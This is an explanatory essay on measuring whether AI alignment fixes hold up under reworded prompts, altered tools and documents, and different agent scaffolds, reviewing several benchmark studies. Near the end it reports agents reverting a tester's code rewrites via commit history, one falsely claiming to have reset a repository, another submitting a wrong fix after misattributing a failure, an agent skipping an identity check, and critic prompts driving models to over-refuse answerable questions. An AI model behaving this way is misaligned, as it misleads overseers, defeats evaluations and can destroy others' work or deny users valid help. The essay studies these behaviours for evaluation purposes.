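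Some formatting changes had large effects. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so developers couldn't learn which formats were good in general. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, a different format reversed their order by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

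That last result is a reason for caution when a fix changes the prompt. A new line such as "never promise a refund before you check the date" adds an instruction, but it also changes the prompt's length and layout, and either could affect the result. To control for this, the tester can add a neutral line of the same length to the version without the fix. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) shows why this control is useful. Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, though not significantly in one, and in six of the seven they lowered it more than mildly toxic language did. Without the random-word test, a reader could have attributed the whole drop with toxic language to its rudeness.

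The spread also depends on how many formats the tester tries. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so spreads measured with different numbers of formats aren't comparable. They report spreads only for task accuracy, mostly in classification, with models from 2023. They note that the method would work with other measures, such as toxicity. A tester could also use the rate of false promises.

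### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring produced much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates for each. One template tells the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and others label the options with numbers instead of the original letters. A scorer that expects a bare letter can mark a correct answer wrong for following the template's format.

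The multiple-choice benchmarks were scored in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options. The flexible method had a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the model's full reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, switching from the rigid to the flexible method cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across prompt templates from 0.28 to 0.005. It also raised the average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently the models rank from one template to another, from about 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

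A program can also serve as the flexible scorer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave nearly the same rank correlation as the model judge (0.959 and 0.965). Newer models don't explain the difference between scorers either, since the same change of scorer reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from the period of FormatSpread.

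The rankings didn't become stable everywhere, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the high and low correlations are both imprecise.

Human labels collected for the same study weaken its conclusion further. For 50 questions from each benchmark, three annotators marked the answers given under each of the 12 templates as right or wrong. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions and varied with the template for the other 27%. The consistent share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

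Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed across the 12 templates, but the model answered 14% of the sampled questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. The average stayed nearly the same because switching templates lost some correct answers and gained about as many others.

The 73% figure also has problems. Requiring 12 identical verdicts is a strict standard, and a question that the model always gets wrong counts as full agreement. On MATH, the templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording. One template for the multiple-choice benchmarks uses the words "do you prefer", and asking which answer the model prefers is arguably different from asking which is right. Hua and colleagues report no repeated runs of an identical prompt, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

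These results all concern task accuracy, but the distinction between averages and single items also applies to alignment. Suppose two wordings each produce false promises in 5% of conversations, but in different ones. Testing with either wording gives the shop the correct rate at which its assistant misleads customers. But for a developer checking that last week's failure is gone, one passing run on one wording is weak evidence, because the same request in other words may still fail.

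### Wording and layout in newer models

The 2026 studies test a wider range of changes on newer models. Kostić and colleagues gave 23 models the same questions reworded with synonyms and with rearranged grammar. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and grammar changes lowered it by 1.64. The models' ranking barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order).

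Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. The Maslow example suggests another explanation, that the synonyms damaged some of the questions, which would lower even a perfect model's score. The study reports no human check of meaning, so the share of the 7.72-point loss that came from damaged questions is unknown. Bigger models lost more on MMLU, which fits either explanation. A model that knew the name of the theory loses the answer when the name disappears, while Llama-3.2-1B, which scored near chance, had little to lose and dropped only 0.9 points. On SQuAD, where models find the answer in a passage and the instructions protected the answer's exact words, the two kinds of change caused similar losses (3.38 and 2.72 points).

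Zhang and Guo compared the effects of rewording a prompt and changing its presentation on agents that reason in several steps, some of which could also take actions. They recorded how often an agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original prompt. This rate was 19.69 points higher for paraphrases and synonyms than for reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence. The rate measures consistency, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse.

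They matched the two groups by the number of characters changed, to rule out that rewording had a larger effect only because it alters more of the text. This matching doesn't control for accidental changes in meaning. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and another accepted or rejected them, while fixed rules produced the other variants. Mistakes in meaning are therefore more likely among the paraphrases and synonyms, the group that showed the larger effect.

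The size of the gap also depends heavily on Qwen models. When Qwen agents are excluded, 48 of the 68 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold remain, and the gap falls to 11.10 points. The 20 excluded combinations must then average roughly 40 points. Qwen models also wrote and checked the rewrites. I would rely on the direction of the result more than on its size.

In their recordings of the agents' steps, the agent usually took the same first action after a rewording, but starting at the second step, its reasoning drifted from the original run. The shop's tester would miss this kind of change if they checked only that the assistant still calls the order tool first.

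Of these studies, the closest to the shop's assistant is by Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow. They tested 11 models on four support tasks: summarizing cases, summarizing chats, answering questions from documents and extracting details from requests. They first sent each prompt twice unchanged to see how much the responses varied on their own. Then they changed one thing at a time.

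| Change | Average score | Drop from identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt twice) | 94.32 | |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone, paraphrase | 85.51 | 8.81 |
| Output format (JSON, XML and others) | 84.04 | 10.28 |
| Input in one language, output in another | 82.06 | 12.26 |
| Whole task in another language | 79.18 | 15.14 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.33 | 17.99 |

The score is 100 minus the percentage of pairs in which the response changed in content and at least one quality rating also changed, either up or down. A score of 85.51 therefore means that 14.49% of the pairs changed in this way, compared with 5.68% when the prompt was identical. A lower score doesn't mean that the responses got worse, although Bogavelli and colleagues describe the drops as lost performance. Some change may also be appropriate when the prompt asks for JSON instead of free text, because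 that is a request for a different output.

The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5.2 scored 93.27 with identical prompts and between 89.06 and 91.25 under every kind of change. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same with identical prompts, 92.80, but fell to 56.97 when the task was in another language. The scores of two open models from OpenAI varied by about 20 points from run to run when the order of the prompt changed, so the figure of 17.99 is also unstable.

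Faithfulness, one of the quality ratings, measures whether a response avoids claims that the supplied documents don't support. A false promise of a refund would lower this rating. That makes it the closest thing to an alignment measure in these studies, but the overall score combines it with completeness, conciseness and other ratings.

### Whether the judge depends on wording too

Replacing a rigid scorer with a language-model judge helps only if the judge is consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 such judges on 880 items that people had already labeled. Depending on the item, the judge decided whether a statement was true, chose the more relevant of two passages, chose the better of two responses, or rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Each judge evaluated every item twice under each of two differently worded instructions.

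The repeats separate the effect of wording from a judge's own noise. The effect of rewording is the rate of matching verdicts when a judge sees the same instruction twice, minus the rate when it sees two wordings of it. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. Several judges came from the same developers and probably share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues found good evidence of a drop above 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy.

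A judge can show only a small drop in agreement under a new wording because its ratings already varied under the original one. Llama 3 8B repeated its coherence ratings perfectly when the prompt stayed the same and kept 66.8% of them under the second wording, a drop of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept only 61.6%, but its drop was just 5.4 points because it repeated only 67.0% of its ratings when nothing changed. The averages therefore leave out any judge whose repeat agreement on a task was below 90%.

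The same problem appeared when one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran inside an agent program that sent it items in batches. Its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and rewording appeared to do less harm. A tester whose judge runs inside a pipeline should therefore measure the judge in that pipeline.

Most of the excess for coherence came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high and low, the excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. For the shop, this favors a yes-or-no question such as "Does this reply promise a refund that the policy forbids?" over a rating of honesty from 1 to 5.

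These findings don't overturn the ARC-Challenge result, because Hua and colleagues varied the prompt of the model under test and kept the judge's instruction fixed. The judge's sensitivity to its own instruction therefore couldn't have added to the differences between templates. The judge was also given the correct answer, which makes the decision easier. But a tester who rewrites the judge's instruction between two cells of a comparison could create a difference or hide one. If 5.7% of verdicts flip, the measured rate of false promises moves by at most 5.7 points, which is about the size of a lost gain of 6 points, and it moves by less if the flips go both ways.

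### Measuring an alignment gain across wordings

To test whether a fix survives rewording, the tester gives the same variants to the system with and without the fix. Suppose the three good versions of the kettle question stand for three sets of rewritten messages, with these results:

| Messages | Without the fix | With the fix | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
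| Reworded | 22% | 9% | 13 points |
| Reformatted | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Portuguese | 24% | 20% | 4 points |

The old assistant's rates were similar across all four sets, between 20% and 24%. The improved assistant's rates ranged from 5% to 20%. So the fix made the system more sensitive to how customers write, because the fix helped a lot with some messages and hardly at all with others.

The average gain on the three shifted sets is about 10.7 points, or 71% retention, but retention for Portuguese is only 27%. Testers should therefore report each kind of change separately. They should also compute confidence intervals over whole groups of paraphrases, since variants of one message tend to fail together.

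The tester can reword the fix as well as the messages. Suppose the developers' line tells the model never to "promise" a refund before it checks the date. If the gain disappears when the line instead forbids it to "offer" or "confirm" one, the developers have found a phrase that works with the current model. The next model may respond to it differently, so they will need to rerun the comparison when they upgrade.

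## Experiments that change the tools, documents and environment

The same customer message can reach the assistant under different conditions on different days. For example, a software update may rename the fields in the order tool, or a database may start to time out. To test the effects of such changes, the tester keeps the user's request and the scaffold fixed and alters only the tool outputs and document contents.

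As with reworded prompts, the oracle must stay valid. An agent can reach a goal in several ways, so most studies of this kind judge the final result, such as the state of a database or whether a program passes unaltered tests.

### One change to the order tool

Suppose the kettle customer writes on 8 April 2026 and the order tool returns this record:

`{"order_id": "K-2041", "purchase_date": "2026-03-04", "price_eur": 39.00}`

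The purchase was 35 days earlier, so the answer is no. The tester now puts a small program between the tool and the assistant. It renames and reorders the fields, rewrites the date and wraps the record in an outer layer:

`{"status": "success", "data": {"priceEur": 39.00, "purchaseDate": "Mar 4, 2026", "orderId": "K-2041"}}`

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes changes like these to an airline's booking tools. When the assistant must also use a new name in its requests, such as "orderId" for "order_id", the program translates the name back before the call reaches the database, so the database works exactly as before.

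The new record contains the same facts, so the answer is still no. But if the program had written the date as "03/04/2026", the assistant could reasonably have read it as 3 April, five days before the message, and approved the refund. The tester would then blame the assistant for an ambiguity the tester had introduced.

Some changes also alter what the assistant should do, and the tester has to update the oracle to match.

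| Change | What the assistant receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| One timeout | An error, then the record on a second try | Try again, then say no |
| Lasting outage | An error every time | Say that it can't check the order, or fetch an employee |
| Partial response | A record without the purchase date | The same as for an outage |
| Irrelevant document | The returns policy and a page about gift cards | Say no |
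| Outdated document | An old 60-day policy and the current one, both dated | Follow the current policy and say no |

One simple check is to write a script that performs the correct steps and run it in every changed environment. If the script can't reach the right final state, the tester shouldn't expect an assistant to reach it. The script won't catch an ambiguous date, because its author knows how to read the date, so a person should also look at a sample of the changed outputs.

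### Rewritten code with the original tests

Software repair suits this design well because tests for judging the result already exist. An agent receives a code repository and a bug description, and has to fix the bug. The fix succeeds if certain failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code in such repositories but left the test files alone, so the criterion for success stayed the same.

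The experiment used 14 transformations. Some resemble ordinary editing, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of an "if" statement and reversing its condition. Others insert code that does nothing. Two of these add unused strings or methods containing words from the bug report, which turn up as decoys when the agent searches for those words.

Rewrites that look harmless can change what a program does. Swapping the two sides of an addition is safe for numbers, but with text it can turn "teapot" into "pottea". Mahmud and colleagues therefore swap the two sides only when their program can determine that both have a suitable type. Adding code that never runs can also change the result if a program inspects its own list of variables.

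To check the transformations, they applied each one everywhere it fitted in three software projects (SymPy, sqlfluff and xarray) and ran all 42,971 of the projects' tests. Every test kept its outcome under all 14 transformations. They didn't repeat this check on the finished variants, which combine several transformations, reasoning that a sequence of harmless changes is also harmless. That is sound if each transformation is harmless in every repository, but the tests can't show this because they can't cover everything a program does. If one variant in fifty were broken, that alone could produce a drop of up to 2 percentage points, close to the average drop in the whole study.

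The study used 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two public collections of real software problems. For each task, a program built 20 variants, each in four steps:

1. Draw three of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each transformation, draw a random share of the files, and always include the files that a correct fix has to change.
3. Rewrite 70% of the suitable places in those files.
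4. For decoys, draw up to five keywords from the bug report, and put each kind of decoy in a limited number of files.

The agent ran 20 times on the original code and once on each variant. Running each variant only once may look careless, but it is the most efficient way to estimate the average effect. If the tester can afford *R* runs and spends *K* of them on each variant, the variance of the measured success rate is

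(Kσ² + ν) / R

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate between variants and ν is the average chance variation within one variant. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, and its success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points between variants. Then σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.12. With 20 variants run once each, the standard error is √(0.16/20), or 8.9 points. With four variants run five times each, it is √(0.32/20), or 12.6 points. Repeating a variant has the same drawback as adding paraphrases of one prompt, since both produce more results without adding many independent cases.

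Mahmud and colleagues ran Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in each of two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds specialized tools and helper agents. With the two benchmarks, this made 16 configurations and 17,280 runs in total.

Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest mean drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The models' robustness depended heavily on the scaffold.

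| Drop in success rate | mini-SWE agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SWE-bench Verified | 0.2 points | 5.5 points |
| MiniMax, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Average of four models, SWE-bench Verified | 1.34 points | 1.88 points |
| Average of four models, SWE-bench Pro | 1.88 points | 3.65 points |

Six of the 16 results were significant. Chance would produce about one if the rewrites had no effect, so this is good evidence that they sometimes matter. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because the confidence intervals cover variation between runs on these tasks but not the choice of tasks. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop, and one task on which Qwen lost 40 points with OpenCode contributes 1.4 of the 5.5 points in the table. No combination of model and scaffold had a significant drop on both benchmarks.

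Comparisons between models have two further weaknesses. Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Opus had already solved, so its score could probably fall further than the others'. They ran new baselines afterward, so selection doesn't exaggerate Opus's drop, but this difference remains. Each agent's own model also picked the decoy keywords, so different models may have faced different decoys.

The rewrites often increased the cost of a run even when the agent still fixed the bug. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, cost rose by 4.0% to 22.9% across all eight configurations, while the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent. Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified took about 20% fewer steps, but wrote more than twice as much per step and cost 4.0% more.

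**Agents that undid the rewrites.** When a variant contained too many decoys, agents often noticed something was wrong and reverted the repository to an earlier state, removing the rewrites. Mahmud and colleagues then limited each kind of decoy to ten files, but some agents still noticed. MiniMax, for example, looked through the commit history, found the rewrites in the latest commit and undid them before writing its fix. Such a run counts as a test on rewritten code even though the agent worked on the original, so the measured drop may be too small. A tester can detect this by checking at the end of each run whether the rewrites are still there.

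### Renamed fields, timeouts and rate limits

The Princeton researchers behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared three kinds of change on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation that checks the final state of a database, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. For each kind of change they calculated

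R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

Fault robustness applies this ratio to failed tool calls, environment robustness to altered formats and names, and prompt robustness to reworded requests. For most models, the first two ratios were close to 1 on τ-bench and still high on GAIA. Prompt robustness varied most, and rewording reduced accuracy the most. Most leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request in τ-bench allows only a few sensible sequences of tool calls, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

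Capping the ratio at 1 hides any improvement. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% after a change of format, the capped ratio is 1, which looks like perfect stability. The uncapped ratio, 1.2, would show that the change had made the tasks easier.

Capping also biases averages downward. Suppose a change has no real effect, but chance gives the measured ratio a standard deviation of 0.1. About half of the measurements will be above 1, and the cap will reduce those to 1 but leave the rest unchanged. The average will then be about 0.96, which looks like a small loss. Testers should publish the two accuracies, or at least the uncapped ratio.

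The high fault ratios are also less reassuring than they look, because few faults reached the agents. The test program interrupted 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each one up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that finally failed was therefore only

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1%

At ten calls per task, about 19% of tasks would contain at least one final failure. Nine in ten faults were explicit errors such as timeouts. Partial, malformed or empty data, which an agent may mistake for a real answer, would appear in only about one call in 500.

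On GAIA, a low environment ratio could come from changes to the tools or to the question's wording, because the test program changed both. For example, it added "please" and "thank you" to questions. On τ-bench, the program changed only the tools and their responses.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repetition, rewording and faults in one measure, a "reliability surface" R(k, ε, λ). It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* repetitions of a task when the tester rewords the request with intensity ε and injects faults at rate λ. Requiring every repetition to succeed is demanding, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on each independent run will succeed in all of eight runs only 66% of the time.

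A surface can reveal conditions that do more harm together than separately. An assistant might handle a hurried message and a timeout well on their own, but forget the customer's question when both occur. Gupta tested only a small part of the surface, with two repetitions, three levels of rewording, and faults either absent or at a level of 0.2. The 1,280 runs covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The oracle checked the final state, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight.

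Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% to 88.12% as the rewording became heavier. The fault results are less consistent. Gupta reports that faults lowered success by 7.5 points for one agent design and 10.0 for another, but another table gives the same drops for rewording. In separate runs with a mixture of faults at the same level, agents still succeeded 96.25% of the time. The 7.5- and 10.0-point drops therefore appear to be rewording results mislabeled as fault results.

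Those separate runs also tested one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses and 75 with rate limits, where a tool refuses calls that come too often. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but a difference of four runs in 80 could easily be due to chance.

### Misleading tools and outdated guidance

Faults did far more harm in *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models with user noise and tool noise. User noise includes ambiguous, contradictory or rambling requests. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing fields, irrelevant material, false information and misleading content.

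Wang and colleagues used a language model to produce the noise. They adjusted its instructions to lower a fixed reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions for every model. The requirement that tasks stay solvable matters most for false information. If the order tool returns the wrong purchase date and nothing else contradicts it, even a perfect assistant will give the wrong answer.

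Averaging the published scores over all the models and reasoning settings gives these success rates:

| Test | No added noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) | 63.6% | 41.8% | 56.5% |
| VitaBench (interactive tasks such as deliveries) | 41.4% | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| Search (questions that need several facts) | 36.4% | 29.2% | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues found that tool noise lowered agents' scores much more than user noise on τ²-bench, by about 22 points compared with 7. On VitaBench the drops were about 10 and 8 points, and user noise did slightly more harm to several models. Their conclusion that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise therefore fits only the τ²-bench results.

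Differences in the severity of the noise may explain why this seems to contradict the Princeton result that tool faults hardly matter and rewording matters most. The Princeton faults were random, mostly explicit errors that usually disappeared before the agent saw them, while Wang and colleagues tuned their noise to cause failures. The studies also used different kinds of user noise, and a contradictory request is harder to follow than one with typing errors. Neither study establishes whether tools or prompts are the greater danger in general. A tester could compare them for one pipeline by taking the rates of tool faults and user noise from that pipeline's logs.

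In *AgentNoiseBench*, failed calls did more harm than any other kind of tool noise, although Gupta's agents handled timeouts almost perfectly. The results probably differ because a retry fixes a brief timeout but not a service that stays unavailable. In the four model families shown, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the beginning or end, so testers should vary when faults occur.

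The study also claims that models with step-by-step reasoning are less robust, because they treat noise as meaningful and build arguments around it. The published averages don't support this as a general rule. Under tool noise, the settings with reasoning kept 69% of their original score on τ²-bench and 80% on VitaBench, compared with 62% and 74% for the settings without it. The reasoning settings kept less only in search (78% compared with 82%). The two groups contain different models, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning helps either.

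**Bad advice in documents.** In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study guidance that agents consult, such as manuals, demonstrations, retrieved examples and notes from earlier attempts. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, programmatically generates navigation, cooking and game environments, and varies the environment as well as the accuracy and relevance of the guidance. They also extend it to realistic web tasks, with noisy or incomplete instructions taken from demonstrations. They report serious failures in current agents.

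A program generates both the environment and the guidance, so the tester knows exactly where the two disagree. The shop's tester can copy this by preparing several versions of the returns policy: the current one as a baseline, one with a missing paragraph, one that is a year old and one for a different product.

If the old policy has a date and the new policy is also in the search results, the assistant should identify which one applies. If the old policy has no date and appears alone, the model can't detect that it is outdated, but the customer still receives a false promise. This is a failure of the pipeline rather than the model, and the shop can fix it only by maintaining its documents or its search program.

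### What these results can say about alignment

These studies mainly measure task success, which can fall when behavior improves. Suppose the order tool is down during 100 conversations, and 70 of the customers are entitled to a refund. If the test checks only for the right refund outcome, an assistant that grants every refund would score 70% while making 30 false promises. An assistant that says it can't check and passes everyone to an employee would make no false promises but score 0%.

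An agent can also behave badly but still reach the right result and get a high task score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gives a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong, but someone who had guessed the reference could have avoided the check in the same way.

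The Princeton researchers had a language model check the τ-bench conversations for violations, including unauthorized changes, wrong payment amounts and missing identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. But the three robustness ratios use accuracy alone, so they don't measure whether violations became more common when the tools changed. The researchers also warn that an agent can score well on reliability while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user wants.

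Records of what agents did under stress are closer to evidence about alignment. Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs by hand. In one, Qwen wrote several times that it had reset the repository when it hadn't. In another, a test failed and Kimi wrongly attributed the failure to code it hadn't edited, then submitted its incorrect fix without trying to resolve the failure. The agents that reverted the latest commit removed only the tester's rewrites, but in a company that commit might contain a colleague's work. The researchers chose most of these runs because something unusual had happened in them, so the runs show that such behavior can occur but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

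*AgentNoiseBench* includes a stricter measure that counts a run as a success only if the final result is correct and a language model judges every step valid. The measure depends on that judge, but it would penalize a false report or a skipped identity check that a final-state oracle misses.

Testers can reuse the changed environments from all these studies but replace the oracle. For the shop, they would run the assistant with and without the fix under the same faults, and sort each conversation into a correct answer, a false promise or a transfer to an employee. The prompt line that tells the model to check the purchase date is an obvious fix to test, because it depends on a tool that may not respond. Suppose it cuts false promises from 20% to 5% when the order tool works, but only from 35% to 30% when the tool is down. Retention is then 5/15, or 33%, and the developers know that the line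 needs an instruction for when the model can't find the date.

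## Experiments that put the same model in a different scaffold

Developers can also keep the model and replace the code around it. Suppose the shop's assistant struggles with long messages, so the developers add a planner. It splits each message into smaller questions, sends each one to a separate copy of the model (a worker), and uses a final call to combine the answers. For the kettle customer, one worker may receive "How does a customer return a kettle?" and another "Does the shop accept unopened goods?" Neither question includes the five weeks, so the final call may still promise a refund even if both workers answer correctly.

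To test whether a scaffold affects a model's behavior, a tester keeps the model and the messages fixed, changes only the scaffold, and measures unwanted behavior in each version. The baseline is usually a direct call to the model. Because each scaffold has its own prompts, the comparison shows the combined effect of the prompts and the rest of the scaffold. The tester needs further runs to identify which part is responsible.

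### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran this experiment on six models in their versions of February 2026. Three were closed models from American companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro), and the others were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The study was pre-registered, meaning that Gringras published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each model answered the same items in four configurations:

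- In a direct call, the model receives the item and answers it.
- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. It had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of its own prompt, and about three quarters of the runs used no tool at all.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, looking for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise it once.
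- Map-reduce works like the shop's planner. One call splits the item into smaller questions, workers answer them separately, and a final call combines the answers.

The items came from four safety benchmarks. BBQ (800 items) contains questions about short passages that invite a stereotype, and the right answer to some questions is that the passage doesn't give enough information. TruthfulQA (817) contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench (500) tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In the sycophancy test (500), a user expresses opinions and then asks a question, and the model fails if it chooses the answer that would please the user.

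After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Most of the excluded answers were Gemini's on the sycophancy test, because the service had supplied an older Gemini model.

| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct call | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

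ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold also passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin that Gringras had fixed in advance. But these averages combine four different definitions of a safe answer. When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed.

An average can hide large changes. The multi-agent scaffold raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer.

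A follow-up experiment suggests why. Gringras compared a direct call with three chains that made the same four calls but gave increasingly forceful instructions to check for bias. The mildest instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful lowered it in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions that the passage answered, up from 9.4%. Because the chains made the same number of calls, the instructions caused the differences between them. A shop that adds a critic to look for false promises should therefore check whether the assistant starts refusing valid refunds.

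The overall score on the refusal benchmark can also mislead. Of its 500 items, 375 are harmless requests, so a system that never refused anything would score 75%, slightly above the models' average of 74.5% with direct calls. Map-reduce raised that average by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of the harmless requests with map-reduce, down from 57.1% with direct calls. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Testers should report results for harmless and harmful requests separately, because otherwise a scaffold that makes a model more compliant may look safer.

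### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras recorded the input to every call in 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models. Answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the call that splits up the item, though some items had no options. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third, so the workers were almost always answering open questions. The final call then received the whole item again, along with the workers' answers, and had to choose an option.

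Gringras tested how much this mattered by adding the answer options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and running five models on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
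| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options explain most of the loss for Opus and apparently none of it for Llama. The figures for the models in between are imprecise, with the interval for GPT-5.2, for example, running from 4% to 67%. Restoring the options also added an instruction to the workers' prompts, which may have had its own effect.

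Two other comparisons support the explanation. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length in a single call that kept the options, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same items, so longer reasoning is probably not the cause. In a small test on 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 with a version built in LangChain, a common software framework. The workers in the LangChain version also see the original question.

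The loss is reproducible on these benchmarks with this scaffold, but much of it occurs because the scaffold fails to pass on the question. This matters in deployment too, because a planner that drops a benchmark's answer options can also drop the purchase date from a customer's message. A tester can check for this by logging the input to every call and searching for the facts that the right answer depends on.

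### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of one item

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested how much a safety score depends on the answer format. He wrote open-ended versions of 220 multiple-choice items and gave both versions to five models.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
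| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge, control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Measured safety was about 5 to 20 points higher when the models answered in their own words than when they picked from multiple-choice options. The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% on the multiple-choice sycophancy items, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% on the open-ended versions.

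These differences aren't purely effects of the format, because the scorer changed with it. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce part of the gap. The control on facts about AI shows a difference close to zero, but it has only ten items and a 95% interval from −16 to +15 points, so it doesn't rule this out. Some MMLU questions also don't make sense without their options, and dropping three such items reduced the MMLU difference in direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

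The format gap can't explain the map-reduce loss either, because open-ended answers scored higher than multiple-choice ones on BBQ, yet map-reduce, which hid the options from the workers, lowered the score. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the biased answer to 28.9% of the ambiguous questions under map-reduce, compared with 2.7% in direct calls. The difference may come from the final call, which must still pick an option after reading answers to narrower questions, but Gringras didn't test this.

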